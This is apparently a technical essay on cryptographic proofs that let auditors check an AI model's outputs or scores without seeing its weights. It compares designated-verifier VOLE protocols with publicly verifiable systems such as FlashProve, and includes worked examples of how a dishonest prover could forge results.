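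The remedy is for the auditor to prove that it knows the secret key. It can prove this to the company before the audit, but if it shares the key with the newspaper, the two could give the proof together. To prevent that, the paper proposes that the auditor prove its knowledge when it registers the key, while it can communicate only with the registration authority. Alternatively, the auditor can give the secret key to the authority, which must then be trustworthy. Liskov and Micali also rely on registered keys, and assume that Alice and Stanford were not yet working together when Alice registered hers.

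### Converting one kind into the other

Anyone who holds a transferable proof can make a designated-verifier proof from it. The model for this is the signature scheme in *Universal Designated-Verifier Signatures* (Steinfeld, Bull and colleagues, 2003). An authority signs a certificate about Alice with an ordinary signature that anyone can check. Alice does not want Bob to spread the certificate, so, without the authority's help, she uses his public key to transform the signature into one that convinces only him.

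The scheme uses a pairing, an operation that combines two numbers and multiplies their exponents. If the authority's secret key is a and Bob's is b, the designated signature is a value with the exponent ab. Alice computes it from the authority's signature, whose exponent is a, and Bob's public key, whose exponent is b. Bob computes the same value from the authority's public key and his own secret key. He accepts if the two values match, because he knows he did not make the one Alice sent. Nobody else can tell whether Alice or Bob computed it.

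The holder of a publicly verifiable proof of a model's score can also make a designated copy for a customer by proving "I have a proof that passes the public check, or I know your secret key" and keeping the original private. The holder does not need the weights, because the check uses only public information. Designated copies offer no protection once the original proof is public. The company can also designate a proof while making it. Li and Zhang join the company's statement and the verifier's with an "or" and prove the combination with an existing system. They tested this on two publicly verifiable systems, Groth16 and Aurora.

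The auditor alone cannot turn a designated-verifier proof into a publicly verifiable one. If it had a procedure for doing so, it could use its own key to forge a designated-verifier proof of a false score, then convert the forgery. The conversion would work because the forgery looks just like a genuine proof and the weights that would expose the false score are secret. The result would be a publicly verifiable proof of a false claim, which a sound public proof system rules out.

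If the auditor later needs a public proof, the company has to make a new one, and it may refuse. Liskov and Micali raise the same problem for the job offer. If Alice cannot prove in court that Berkeley signed it, Berkeley can back out. Chaum's solution is for the signer to name in advance a trusted confirmer, who can later turn the signature into an ordinary one that anyone can check. For proofs of computation, Campanelli and Khoshakhlagh's *Succinct Publicly-Certifiable Proofs* (2021) presents a system in which a prover publishes a proof that others can later certify for everyone. Both solutions have to be part of the design from the start, and both leave the conversion to someone other than the verifier.

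### Why a company might not want its proof to travel

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model but still reveals the result of the check. For example, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system for proving that a decision tree (a model that classifies cases through a series of simple questions) was trained under fairness constraints. The tree and its training data stay confidential, but the result of such a check may be sensitive too. If an audit finds that a model gives dangerous answers to 4 per cent of requests and a transferable proof of that figure leaks, anyone who obtains the proof can verify the figure.

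This has already happened with email. Mail servers often sign messages to help block spam, and *Breaking and repairing deniable messaging using remote attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2018) points out that these signatures let the public verify leaked emails without trusting whoever stole them. A company that expects its audit results to be leaked and verified in the same way might agree to fewer tests.

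Other reasons are commercial. The software vendor wants only paying customers to be able to check its signatures, and Berkeley does not want its offer used as a bargaining chip. Li and Zhang mention trading partners who need to prove to each other that a transaction is valid but do not want third parties to know about it.

Coercion is a more serious reason to prevent a proof from being passed on. Jakobsson and colleagues describe a voting centre that proves to a voter that it counted his vote. If the proof is transferable, a coercer can force him to prove how he voted. With a designated-verifier proof, the voter could have forged whatever he shows, so it wouldn't convince the coercer.

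The auditor can still tell people what it found. Steinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a designated verifier can reveal what a certificate contains, though he cannot show that it is authentic. Dodis and colleagues note that a designated proof also shows that one of two parties made it, in this case the company or the auditor. A reader who thinks the auditor had no reason to forge the proof will therefore suspect that the company made it.

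Jakobsson and colleagues assume that Cindy does not trust Bob, since otherwise she could take his word. That assumption fits an audit firm badly, because its business depends on people taking its word. In an appendix, they consider the case where everyone believes Bob is too honest to forge anything. Alice then encrypts the transcript for him, so that a thief cannot show that the stolen file is more than random data. The encryption protects against theft, but it does not stop an auditor from telling others what the proof showed.

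Even forgeable records often convince people. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (2025) examined 140 Swiss court cases that used chat messages as evidence and found none that considered deniability. Leiken and Park (2025), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, argue that such courts are working as they should, because almost all evidence is forgeable and judges weigh it by asking who produced it and why. They compare ideal deniable communication to a conversation on a walk in the woods. Someone told about it later can judge what was said only by how much they trust the person repeating it. An electronic transcript is usually more persuasive than such a retelling, since faking a transcript takes effort.

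A verifier's word is also more credible when it goes against the verifier's own interest. Leiken and Park give the example of a creditor who confirms that she has released someone from a debt, even though this costs her money. An auditor whom the company pays is in a similar position when it reports a failure. A newspaper would have good reason to believe bad news from that auditor and less reason to believe good news, so a designated-verifier proof protects the company least when the company wants to keep the finding quiet.

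## Proofs checked with the verifier's secret key

The check with a stored row s covers only one matrix, and the auditor needs the weights to prepare it. Proofs based on vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE) also depend on a number that the auditor keeps secret, but they work for any computation and hide the weights. They are the main practical kind of designated-verifier proof for machine learning.

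### A line and a secret point

In a VOLE proof, the company commits separately to each weight, each hidden input and the result of each multiplication. For every such value w it holds a random number M, called a tag. The auditor has one secret number D for the whole session and, for each value, a key

K = M + Dw.

The company knows w and M but not D or K. The auditor knows D and K but learns nothing about w from them, because M is random.

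One can picture w and M as a straight line with slope w and height M at zero. The auditor knows the height of that line at a single secret point, D. To reveal w, the company sends w and M, and the auditor checks the equation. If the company wants to pass off another value w′, it needs a tag M′ with M′ + Dw′ = M + Dw, which means that

D = (M′ − M)/(w − w′).

Two lines with different slopes cross only once, so a prover who claims a false value has to guess D and gets a single try. The guess succeeds with probability 1/|F| (Baum and Scholl, 2024, *ZK Proofs From VOLE and VOLE-in-the-Head*).

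VOLE is the procedure that distributes these numbers without revealing D to the company or w to the auditor. It usually has two stages. In the first, a short exchange of very little data gives each side a small seed, which it expands on its own machine into a long list. The company then holds tags for a list of random values r, and the auditor holds the matching keys. The security of this stage usually rests on the difficulty of solving linear equations when some of them contain errors, a problem known as learning parity with noise. In the second stage, the company commits to each real value w by sending the difference w − r, which is one field element, and the auditor adds D(w − r) to its key.

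Additions need no messages. If the company adds the tags of x and y and the auditor adds the keys, the company holds a correct tag for x + y and the auditor holds the matching key. Multiplying by a public constant works the same way, so only products of two hidden values need a proof.

### The multiplication check

Suppose that the company has committed to x, y and z and claims that xy = z. The auditor computes K_x K_y − D K_z from its own keys. Replacing each key by M + Dw gives

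K_x K_y − D K_z = M_x M_y + D(x M_y + y M_x − M_z) + D²(xy − z).

If the claim is true, the last term vanishes. The company then sends A₀ = M_x M_y and A₁ = x M_y + y M_x − M_z, and the auditor checks that A₀ + D A₁ equals its own number. If the claim is false, the D² term remains. For any two numbers the company sends, the difference between the two sides is a polynomial of degree 2 in D, which is zero for at most two values of D. A false product therefore passes with probability at most 2/|F|.

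One of the multiplications in the earlier example modulo 101 was 5 × 6 = 30. Let the tags of 5, 6 and 30 be 20, 7 and 40, and let D be 10. The auditor's keys are then 70, 67 and 37, and the auditor computes 70 × 67 − 10 × 37 = 4320, which is 78 modulo 101. The company sends A₀ = 39 and A₁ = 14, and 39 + 10 × 14 = 179, which is also 78 modulo 101.

Now suppose the company commits to 31 instead of 30, with the same tag. The auditor's number becomes 79, but the honest formulas still give 78. The company's best plan is to guess two values of D. If it guesses 10 and 20, it sends 37 and 85. These pass if D is 10 or 20, and fail for the other 99 possible values.

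Unmasked, A₀ and A₁ would reveal some information about x and y to the auditor. To prevent this, the company commits to one extra random value, then adds that value to A₁ and its tag to A₀. The auditor adds the matching key to its side of the check, so the check still works.

The company doesn't have to send two numbers for every multiplication either. After it has committed to everything, the auditor sends a random r, and both sides multiply the checks by r, r², r³ and so on, then add up the results. For m multiplications, the error is at most (m + 2)/|F|. With a million multiplications and a field of 2⁶¹ elements, that is about 4 in 10¹³.

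Matrix products allow a larger saving. Once the company has committed to every entry of W, B and C, the auditor sends a random row u and a random column v. Both sides now know u and v, so they can compute the tags and keys for a = uW, b = Bv and c = uCv on their own. The company must then show that a · b = c. The sum of all the products K_a K_b, minus D K_c, is again a polynomial whose D² term vanishes only if this equation holds. One check therefore covers all 69 billion multiplications in the example with 4096 × 4096 matrices. The company still has to commit to about 50 million entries, or 400 megabytes at 8 bytes each.

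### What someone who knows D can forge

A company that learns D during the session can open any commitment as any value w′ by choosing M′ = M + D(w − w′). In the example, it could open the 5 as an 8 with the tag 20 + 10 × (5 − 8), which is 91 modulo 101. The auditor would compute 91 + 10 × 8 = 171, which reduces to 70 and matches the key. The company can fake products just as easily, because it can calculate the auditor's keys, pick any A₁ and choose A₀ to fit. The forgery works for a single weight, the final score, or both, and the auditor's checks cannot detect it.

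These proofs are deniable because the auditor knows D from the start and can write a passing transcript without the company. The auditor makes up the differences w − r and the value of A₁, then computes the A₀ that passes the check.

If the auditor uses a new D for every session, the company gains nothing from learning the old one afterwards, as with the challenges in sum-check. (A variant called VOLE-in-the-head makes D a public challenge that comes after the company's commitments, and so produces proofs that anyone can check.)

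### Why proving is cheap and talking is expensive

For each multiplication, the company performs a few field operations and sends about one field element. It can prove each step as it runs the model and then discard it, whereas most systems for short proofs have to encode the whole computation as one large object. Weng (2024) reports in *A New Paradigm for Efficient and Scalable Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that proving is 10 to 1,000 times faster than with the main families of short, non-interactive proofs, and memory use stays constant however long the computation is.

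Dittmer, Ishai and Ostrovsky (2021), in *Line-Point Zero Knowledge and Its Applications*, calculate that the prover does less than four times the work of the bare computation, and the verifier less than five times. These figures leave out the work of preparing the random tags, and the "bare computation" is already arithmetic in a finite field. Baum and Scholl quote measurements of QuickSilver, a VOLE system from 2021, at 4.8 million multiplications a second on one processor thread and 8.9 million on four, including preparation. An ordinary processor core can do a billion or more plain multiplications a second, so proving a model this way is still hundreds of times slower than running it.

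The reasoning behind the design is that a short proof is worth producing when many people will check it. Dittmer and colleagues argue that if one auditor checks a proof once, the prover's time and memory become the bottleneck. Baum, Braun and colleagues (2021) likewise write in *Appenzeller to Brie* that these protocols give up short proofs and public verifiability to scale better to very large computations.

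The auditor also has to follow the whole computation step by step and compute a key for every value the company commits to, so its work and the traffic both grow with the size of the model. A model with 13 billion weights would need about 100 gigabytes just for the commitments to the weights. A laptop would have enough memory to check a large model, but the check might take a long time.

### Neural networks and decision trees

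Weng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Mystique*, were the first to prove the output of a neural network with more than 100 layers. The network, ResNet-101, recognises objects in small images and has 42.5 million parameters. One proof took 28 minutes when both the model and the image were secret, and 5 minutes when the model was public. Converting to field arithmetic lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02 per cent.

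Most of that time went into non-linear functions. Mystique handled them by converting each number into bits and simulating a circuit of logic gates, which can take thousands of gates for one division. In *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute more than 80 per cent of a ResNet-101 inference to this step and replace it with lookup tables. A single table covering every number in their 61-bit field would need 2⁶¹ rows, so they split each number into 12-bit digits and use tables with 4,096 rows.

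Splitting a number into digits gives a company a way to cheat. Modulo 101, 5 and 106 are the same number, so the company could supply the binary digits of 106 when the value is 5. The digits would add up correctly, but 106 is in the range that stands for negative numbers, so ReLU would turn the 5 into 0. Hao and colleagues therefore also prove that the digits form a number smaller than the modulus.

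They tested each function 100,000 times on one thread of an Amazon server (a c5.9xlarge), over a simulated connection of 500 megabits per second, and ran Mystique under the same conditions:

| Function | Time, Hao and colleagues | Data sent | Time, Mystique | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.9 s | 30 MB | 3.2 min | 58 MB |
| GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU | 33 s | 338 MB | 45 min | 655 MB |
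| Softmax, which turns 10 scores into probabilities | 78 s | 816 MB | 3.9 h | 3,972 MB |
| Normalisation of 16 values | 176 s | 1,787 MB | 2.7 h | 2,220 MB |

Speed improves by a factor of 50 to 179, but communication improves by a factor of less than five. These tests also cover only single functions. The smallest version of GPT-2 evaluates GELU 36,864 times for each token. At these rates, proving those evaluations alone would take about 12 seconds and 125 megabytes per token. Peng and colleagues describe a later framework by Lu and colleagues that combines VOLE with lookup proofs and covers whole models, including transformers, the type of network behind language models.

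Among published proofs of this kind, proofs of training exchange the most data. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a company trained a set of decision trees correctly with XGBoost, a method that banks use widely for fraud detection. The proof checks that each split in the finished trees was the best one available, without repeating the training, which lets the prover handle many trees at once. For 100 trees and a data set of about 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower one, and the two sides exchanged 61 gigabytes. For a larger data set about forest cover, the proof took 53 minutes and the two sides exchanged 154 gigabytes. Each side used one thread of an Amazon m5.2xlarge server and less than 1 gigabyte of memory. At 100 megabits per second, transferring the 154 gigabytes alone would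 take more than three hours.

Melissaris and colleagues also compared a simplified version of their system with Sparrow, which produces publicly verifiable proofs for random forests (large collections of separately trained trees). With 262,144 records, Sparrow took 155 minutes, while the VOLE system took 26 minutes, or 53 on the slower network. Unlike Sparrow, their system also hides the shape of the trees. At least for this task, a proof that only one verifier can trust is three to six times faster to produce on a local network. They suggest a publicly verifiable version as future work and expect its proofs to take longer to produce.

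Two results from 2026 weaken this pattern. In *LogVOLE* (Ng, Rindal and Shah, 2026), the company authenticates a short digest of its values and both sides expand the result, which avoids sending one difference per value. The system proves a product of two 1024 × 1024 matrices in about 4 seconds on one thread with 226 kilobytes of communication, whereas sending 8 bytes for each entry of the three matrices would take about 25 megabytes. Communication therefore no longer has to grow in step with the computation, although the auditor's work still does. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-interactive system for language models whose efficiency is competitive with the best interactive protocols. If that holds for large models, the speed advantage of designated-verifier proofs may be temporary.

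### A new session for each verifier

The company's tags work with only one auditor's D. If a second auditor has its own D, the company must run the proof again, so the total proving work grows with the number of auditors. Two auditors could share one D, but then each would have to trust the other not to leak it.

A dishonest company that repeats the proof could use different weights in each session, because the commitments inside a session exist only between the company and that session's auditor. The company therefore has to link the values in every session to its published commitment. Mystique includes a protocol for this that converts publicly committed values into values with tags. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) applies the same idea to queries from a model's users. Each client gives the auditor a hash commitment to its query, and the protocol converts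 these hashes into tagged values, so that the company cannot rewrite its records before a fairness audit.

The conversion used to take a lot of computation, because proving that a value matches a hash means proving that the hash was computed correctly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a commitment that works directly with VOLE in *Committed Vector Oblivious Linear Evaluation and Its Applications*, making the conversion 28 times more efficient than in the earlier approach. A company can use one committed list of values with many parties, though it must still hold a session with each of them.

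### One message and a stored key

Some designated-verifier proofs consist of a single message. The auditor creates a secret verification key once, and the company can then send proofs at any time. VOLE can work this way. Dittmer and colleagues describe versions in which the auditor publishes one short message that many provers can use, and LogVOLE has a similar mode with a fixed D.

An older line of work began with customers who rent computing power. In *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2010), Gennaro, Gentry and Parno showed how a client with a small computer can delegate a function to a worker it doesn't trust. The client writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and picks two long random strings for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. It gives the worker encrypted tables that turn the strings on a gate's inputs into the right string on its output. For each job, the worker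 receives one string per input wire, works through the tables and returns the string on the output wire. The client then looks up whether that string means 0 or 1. To report a false result, the worker would have to guess the other string, which it has never seen.

A worker who saw strings for several inputs would soon collect both strings for some wires. The client therefore encrypts the input strings with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, and uses a new key for each job. Preparing the tables takes about as much work as computing the function, but the client prepares them only once.

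This design fits a customer who owns a model and rents a machine to run it. It has a serious drawback in an audit, because whoever prepares the tables must know the function, including the weights. Running a large network under fully homomorphic encryption would also be extremely slow.

Designated-verifier succinct arguments produce short proofs and can hide the model's weights. In a common design, the company writes its whole computation as a long list of numbers π. The auditor has a few secret lists q and needs the weighted sums q · π, which satisfy a simple equation if the computation is correct. The auditor publishes the lists q in encrypted form. The company, which cannot read them, computes the encrypted sums and sends them as its proof. The auditor then decrypts the sums and tests the equation. The proof is a few encrypted numbers, whatever the size of the model.

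If the company could read the lists, it could make up sums that fit, just as it could forge answers once it knew s. The encryption must also stop the company from doing anything with the hidden numbers except adding them and multiplying them by constants. This requirement, called linear targeted malleability, is a strong assumption about the encryption scheme. It is due to Bitansky and colleagues, and Weng describes it for a related VOLE protocol. To make the proof short, the company must perform an operation on encrypted data for each entry of a very long list.

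### What rejections reveal

Unlike fresh challenges, a stored key can leak through rejected proofs. Each time the auditor rejects a false proof, the company learns that its guess about the key was wrong, and it can use this to improve its next guess because the key stays the same.

In the small check modulo 101, the auditor's secret row was s = (4, 9). If the company adds an error e to the correct answer, the auditor accepts exactly when s · e = 0. The company doesn't know s, so it tries the errors (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on. The first 22 fail, but (1, 22) passes because 4 + 9 × 22 = 202, which is 0 modulo 101. The company still doesn't know s, but it can now add any multiple of (1, 22) to any correct answer and the auditor will accept the result. The false answer in the earlier example, (42, 40), differs from the true one by 9 times this error.

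The rejections help the prover even before its search succeeds. After 40 rejections, the chance that its next false answer passes has risen from 1/101 to 1/62.

In a large field, this search is almost certain to fail. With 2⁶¹ elements, if a company submitted a million false answers, the chance that any of them would pass is about 4 in 10¹³. The search is also almost certain to fail against a VOLE proof with a fixed D, because each false product rules out at most two values of D.

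Other designs reveal much more of the auditor's key with each rejection. Suppose the key is a string of bits, and for each bit the company supplies two values, of which the auditor secretly uses one. If the company spoils one of the two values, the auditor rejects only if it used that one, so its decision reveals one bit of the key. After 128 such proofs, the company knows all of a 128-bit key. Dittmer and colleagues note that protocols built on this kind of secret choice, called oblivious transfer, are not fully reusable, and that this is to some extent inherent. VOLE avoids the problem because the auditor's secret is a single number from a large field.

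The scheme of Gennaro, Gentry and Parno has the same weakness. The worker can set the first bit of the encrypted output string to 0 without decrypting it, then return the result. The client accepts only if the bit was already 0, so the worker learns that bit. By repeating this for each bit, over jobs whose right output it knows to be 1, the worker can learn the whole string for 1 and later return it when the right output is 0. The guarantee therefore holds only if the worker never learns which results the client rejected. If the worker can learn this, the client has to prepare new tables after each rejection.

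Reusable soundness rules out such attacks. It guarantees that a false proof has only a negligible chance of passing, even if the company has already submitted many proofs of its choice under the same key and learned the verdict on each. This matters in an audit because the company usually learns the verdict from whether it gets its certificate, and the public may learn it too. Without reusable soundness, the auditor should replace its key after every rejection. It might also ask why the proof failed, since an honest company with working software always passes.

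The guarantee covers only verdicts. If the auditor's software also reports by how much the two sides of a check differ, a company facing the small check can submit the errors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and learn 4 and 9 from the reported differences. In a VOLE proof, a single such report can reveal D, because if the company opens w as w + 1 with the old tag, the two sides differ by exactly D.

### What the auditor has to get right

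Whatever the scheme, the auditor can rely on the result only under these conditions:

- The company doesn't learn D before it has sent its last message, or a stored key for as long as the auditor uses it.
- The auditor's machine draws its secrets at random and really carries out the checks. Tampered software that accepts everything looks the same from outside as a successful audit.
- Nothing except the verdict leaves the session, including error messages and differences in response time. If several companies send proofs under the same key, the auditor has to count their rejections together, because they could pool what they learn.

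## Proofs that anyone can check

Outsiders cannot tell whether an auditor met these conditions, because they did not see it draw its secrets or run its checks. A proof for the public therefore has to work without a secret that somebody could leak or a person who sends the challenges at the right moment. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could use such proofs in an audit. The company runs a model with secret weights on a test set, proves that the model produced the outputs, and packages the proofs as an attestation of the score. A customer can then check the attestation without repeating the test.

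### A hash function in place of the auditor

The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces the auditor's random challenges with the output of a hash function. For the sum-check proof of a matrix product, it works like this:

1. The company hashes the whole statement: the description of the computation, the commitment to the weights, the inputs and the claimed result C. The hash gives the random point (u, v).
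2. The company computes the first polynomial, g₁, and hashes it together with everything so far. The result is the challenge r₁.
3. It continues in the same way through the remaining rounds, then publishes all its messages as one file.
4. Anyone who has the file recomputes the hashes and carries out the auditor's checks.

The transcript of a live audit doesn't show whether the company knew a challenge in advance. Here the hash prevents the company from knowing r₁ before it chooses g₁, because r₁ is computed from g₁ and changing one digit of g₁ changes r₁ unpredictably. The hash must also cover the whole statement. If it left out C, the company could compute the point first and then pick a false matrix with the right value at that point, such as [[36, 7], [44, 7]] in the earlier example.

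The transformation works only for public-coin protocols. Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash cannot supply a value that the company must not know, such as the auditor's stored row s or the number D in a VOLE proof.

The usual security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random number for each new input and the same number for a repeated input. A real hash function is a short public program, and the argument does not automatically apply to it. In 2025, cryptographers showed that the transformation can fail for some systems based on sum-check if the computation being proved evaluates the hash function. Designers responded with hash functions too complex for that computation to evaluate.

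### Retrying in private

A company that cheats in a live audit gets one attempt, and the auditor sees it fail. If a hash function generates the challenge instead, the company can try a false message, look at the resulting challenge, and discard the attempt if that challenge doesn't let it cheat.

In the example modulo 101, the company had to defend a total that was 3 too high. It can add the line e(X) = a + (3 − 2a)X to the honest polynomial for any a, since e(0) + e(1) is always 3. Each a gives a different hash, and the forgery succeeds if the hash is the point where the line is zero. This happens with probability about 1/101 per attempt, so a computer would find a forgery almost at once.

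In a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the company needs about 2⁶⁰ attempts at a single round. A machine that makes a billion attempts a second would take 36 years, but ten thousand such machines would take less than a day and a half. A soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, is low enough for a live audit, but offline, one of these machines could make 2⁴⁰ attempts in 18 minutes. Public proofs therefore usually aim for an error of around 2⁻¹²⁸, which would require about 10¹⁸ years of attempts on all ten thousand machines.

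Repeating a weak check needs care too. If a check with an error of 1/2 is repeated 128 times and a hash supplies the challenges one round at a time, a cheating company can retry each round until it passes, which takes about 256 attempts in total instead of 2¹²⁸. To prevent this, the protocol must make the company fix its first messages for all 128 repetitions before a single hash supplies all the challenges.

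Before the prover gets a challenge, some systems also make it solve a small puzzle, such as finding a number whose hash begins with twenty zero bits. An honest company solves the puzzle once, after about a million hashes, while a forger has to solve it again for every attempt.

The company can retry in the same way if a hash of its commitment picks the test questions. Suppose its model answers 91 per cent of a large question bank correctly and the test uses 100 questions. The company can commit to the same weights a thousand times, with a different random string each time, and see which questions each commitment would select. It will almost certainly find a set on which the model scores 98 or better. The questions therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as an auditor or a random beacon (a public source of unpredictable numbers).

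### Public parameters with a secret behind them

The shortest public proofs take only a few hundred bytes, but many of them need a trusted setup. They resemble the designated-verifier arguments in which the auditor publishes encrypted lists. In a one-time setup, someone picks a secret number τ and publishes g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on, from which nobody can feasibly work out τ. The company writes its data as a polynomial P and combines the published values into the commitment g^P(τ) without knowing τ. Testing the encrypted sums required the auditor's key, but here anyone can do the test with a pairing, an operation that multiplies hidden exponents.

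To prove that P(z) = y, the company divides P(X) − y by X − z. The division leaves no remainder exactly when the claim is true. The company publishes the quotient Q in the hidden form g^Q(τ), and readers use the pairing to check that

Q(τ) · (τ − z) = P(τ) − y.

Let P(X) = 5X + 3 modulo 101, and let τ be 10. P(2) is 13, the quotient is 5, and both sides of the check equal 40. Suppose someone who kept τ wants to claim that P(2) = 20. No quotient polynomial exists for this false value, but the check uses only the quotient's value at τ, so the forger needs just one number. The forger divides P(10) − 20, which is 33, by 10 − 2 and gets 42. The check passes because 42 × 8 = 336, which is 33 modulo 101.

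Whoever holds τ can forge proofs for any company that uses the same parameters. These forgeries look like any other proof, and every reader will accept them. By contrast, a leak of an auditor's secret key harms only the people who rely on that auditor.

Multi-party ceremonies reduce this risk. The first participant picks a secret factor, say 7, and publishes g^7, g^(7²) and so on. The second picks 12 and raises the first value to the power 12, the next to the power 12², and so on. A third does the same with 41. The parameters now hide the product of the three factors, 10 modulo 101, which none of the participants has seen. Each participant also proves that it built on the previous list, so the last one cannot discard the others' factors.

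Forging a proof now takes all three factors. If the first two participants pool theirs, they know only that τ is 84 times an unknown number, which could be anything except zero. The setup is therefore safe as long as at least one participant deletes its factor. A regulator, a rival company and a consumer group could take part in a ceremony for model audits, and each would need to trust only itself. Anyone who did not take part has to trust that at least one participant deleted its factor, because nobody can prove that they kept no copy.

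### Spot checks on a hashed table

Transparent proof systems have no leftover secret, because their parameters come only from public values. Many of them need nothing but a hash function.

In a typical design, the company starts with a list of a million numbers and finds the polynomial of degree below a million that passes through them. It then makes a table of this polynomial's values at two million points. Two different polynomials of degree below a million agree at fewer than a million points, so a table made from a false list differs from the true one in more than half of its entries. A few random spot checks are therefore likely to find a difference.

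To commit to the table, the company hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Another hash determines the positions for the spot checks. The company reveals the entry at each position, along with the 21 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the final hash. If each check has an even chance of exposing a lie, the chance that a lie passes all 128 checks is 2⁻¹²⁸. At 32 bytes each, the neighbouring hashes for these checks take up about 86 kilobytes, and a proof for a large model requires checks on many tables. The company also has to show that the table comes from a polynomial of the right degree, which takes further rounds of spot checks.

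The revealed entries depend on the weights, so the company has to mask them. Masking used to be a weak point of hash-based systems. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to one family of these systems and increases the prover's work by about 3 per cent.

### VOLE-in-the-head

The soundness of VOLE proofs ordinarily depends on the auditor's secret number D, but *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head* (Baum, Braun and colleagues, 2023) shows how to let anyone check them without that secret. The company runs both sides of the VOLE procedure on its own machine and commits to the result. It receives D only at the very end, as a public challenge.

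In a small field with N elements, the company generates N random numbers t₀, t₁, and so on, and commits to each of them. The random value r and its tag M are then

r = Σ tₓ and M = −Σ x · tₓ.

The company commits to its real data by publishing the differences w − r, as in the live version, and completes its multiplication proofs. Only then does the hash function supply D. The company reveals all the random numbers except the one at position D, and the reader computes

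K = Σ (D − x) · tₓ = M + Dr.

This is the key the auditor would have held. The reader doesn't need the missing number, because it is multiplied by D − D = 0. The company must keep that number hidden, because anyone with all N numbers could compute r and recover the data.

For example, let the five numbers modulo 5 be 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2. Then r = 2 and M = 2. If D turns out to be 3, the company keeps t₃ to itself, and the reader computes 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 13, which is 3 modulo 5. This matches M + Dr = 8, which is also 3 modulo 5.

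A company can still cheat by correctly guessing D in advance, which would happen on average once in 256 attempts with N = 256. Making N enormous is impractical because the company has to generate all N numbers. Baum and colleagues instead combine many small instances, so a forger must guess many values of D at once. For large fields, they add an error-correcting code, which forces a forger to change several entries at a time.

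This is why the publicly verifiable version sends more data. For a computation with about a million multiplications in a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements, the designated-verifier original sends one field element per multiplication. VOLE-in-the-head sends three for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸, or two for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. For circuits of logic gates, the original sends 1 bit per gate, while VOLE-in-the-head sends 16 bits for the lower error and 5 for the higher. The prover does little extra computation, and Baum and colleagues expect the version for logic gates to run at least as fast as QuickSilver.

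A proof that anyone can check needs only two to three times as much data as the live version, but the data still grows in proportion to the computation. The commitments to 13 billion weights took about 100 gigabytes in the live version. At the same ratio, they would take 200 to 300 gigabytes in a publicly checkable proof, and everyone who wanted to check it would have to download them. The method is better suited to small statements, such as the digital signatures of about 6 kilobytes in the 2023 paper.

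### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a hash-based system that makes public proofs practical for a much larger model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the system, which Anthropic's researchers built with colleagues from several universities and companies. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

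Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. According to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to one of 128 experts and to one expert that all tokens share, so about 17 billion weights take part. FlashProve does the compute-heavy proving only for the experts that ran. It also proves that the model picked the right experts, without revealing which ones it picked.

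The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. After that, one H100, a graphics processor for data centres, proves about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anyone can check it without a graphics processor, in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

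The speed of 110 tokens a second comes from proving 24 requests together in 223 seconds. A single request takes about 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens a second. Both speeds include every token in the 1,024-token window, most of which belong to the prompt. 孙 reports that each proof in the main test covers only one output token, the one right after the prompt, and shows that the committed model gave it the highest score. With 24 requests proved together, the processor therefore proves one new token about every nine seconds on average.

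The one-token limit applies to the test, not the system. When the researchers had each proof cover every token of a reply, the proving time did not change measurably, and the speed was 39.1 reply tokens a second. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves all the tokens that a model generates for a prompt.

Proving takes far more computing time than running the model. The researchers compared FlashProve with vLLM, a common program for running language models, on eight H100 processors. Per processor, a proof took about 72 times as long as vLLM needed to read the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. The ratio would probably be lower if proving were compared with writing a long reply, because a language model reads faster than it writes. It can process all the tokens in a prompt at once.

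Comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, shows how quickly the field is moving. 孙 reports that, for the same model, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof, which took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. VerInf ran on a much weaker machine and proved a somewhat different task, but the difference in hardware does not explain why its proof was 5,000 times as large as the newer system's.

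These figures make a public audit look feasible. For a test of 10,000 short questions with one-token answers, such as multiple choice, a single H100 could produce the proofs in about 26 hours, and they would fill 188 gigabytes. Checking them one at a time on 24 threads would take almost two days. A single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so checking 24 proofs at once, with one thread each, would take about two and a half hours if the machine had enough memory.

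Many real audits would not fit into this format, because the prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens. Checking whether a model can carry out a long programming task, or whether it behaves worse late in a conversation, takes far more. The test also used weights already rounded to 4 bits. A live service that rounds differently may sometimes choose a different token, and its honest reply would then not match the proved one.

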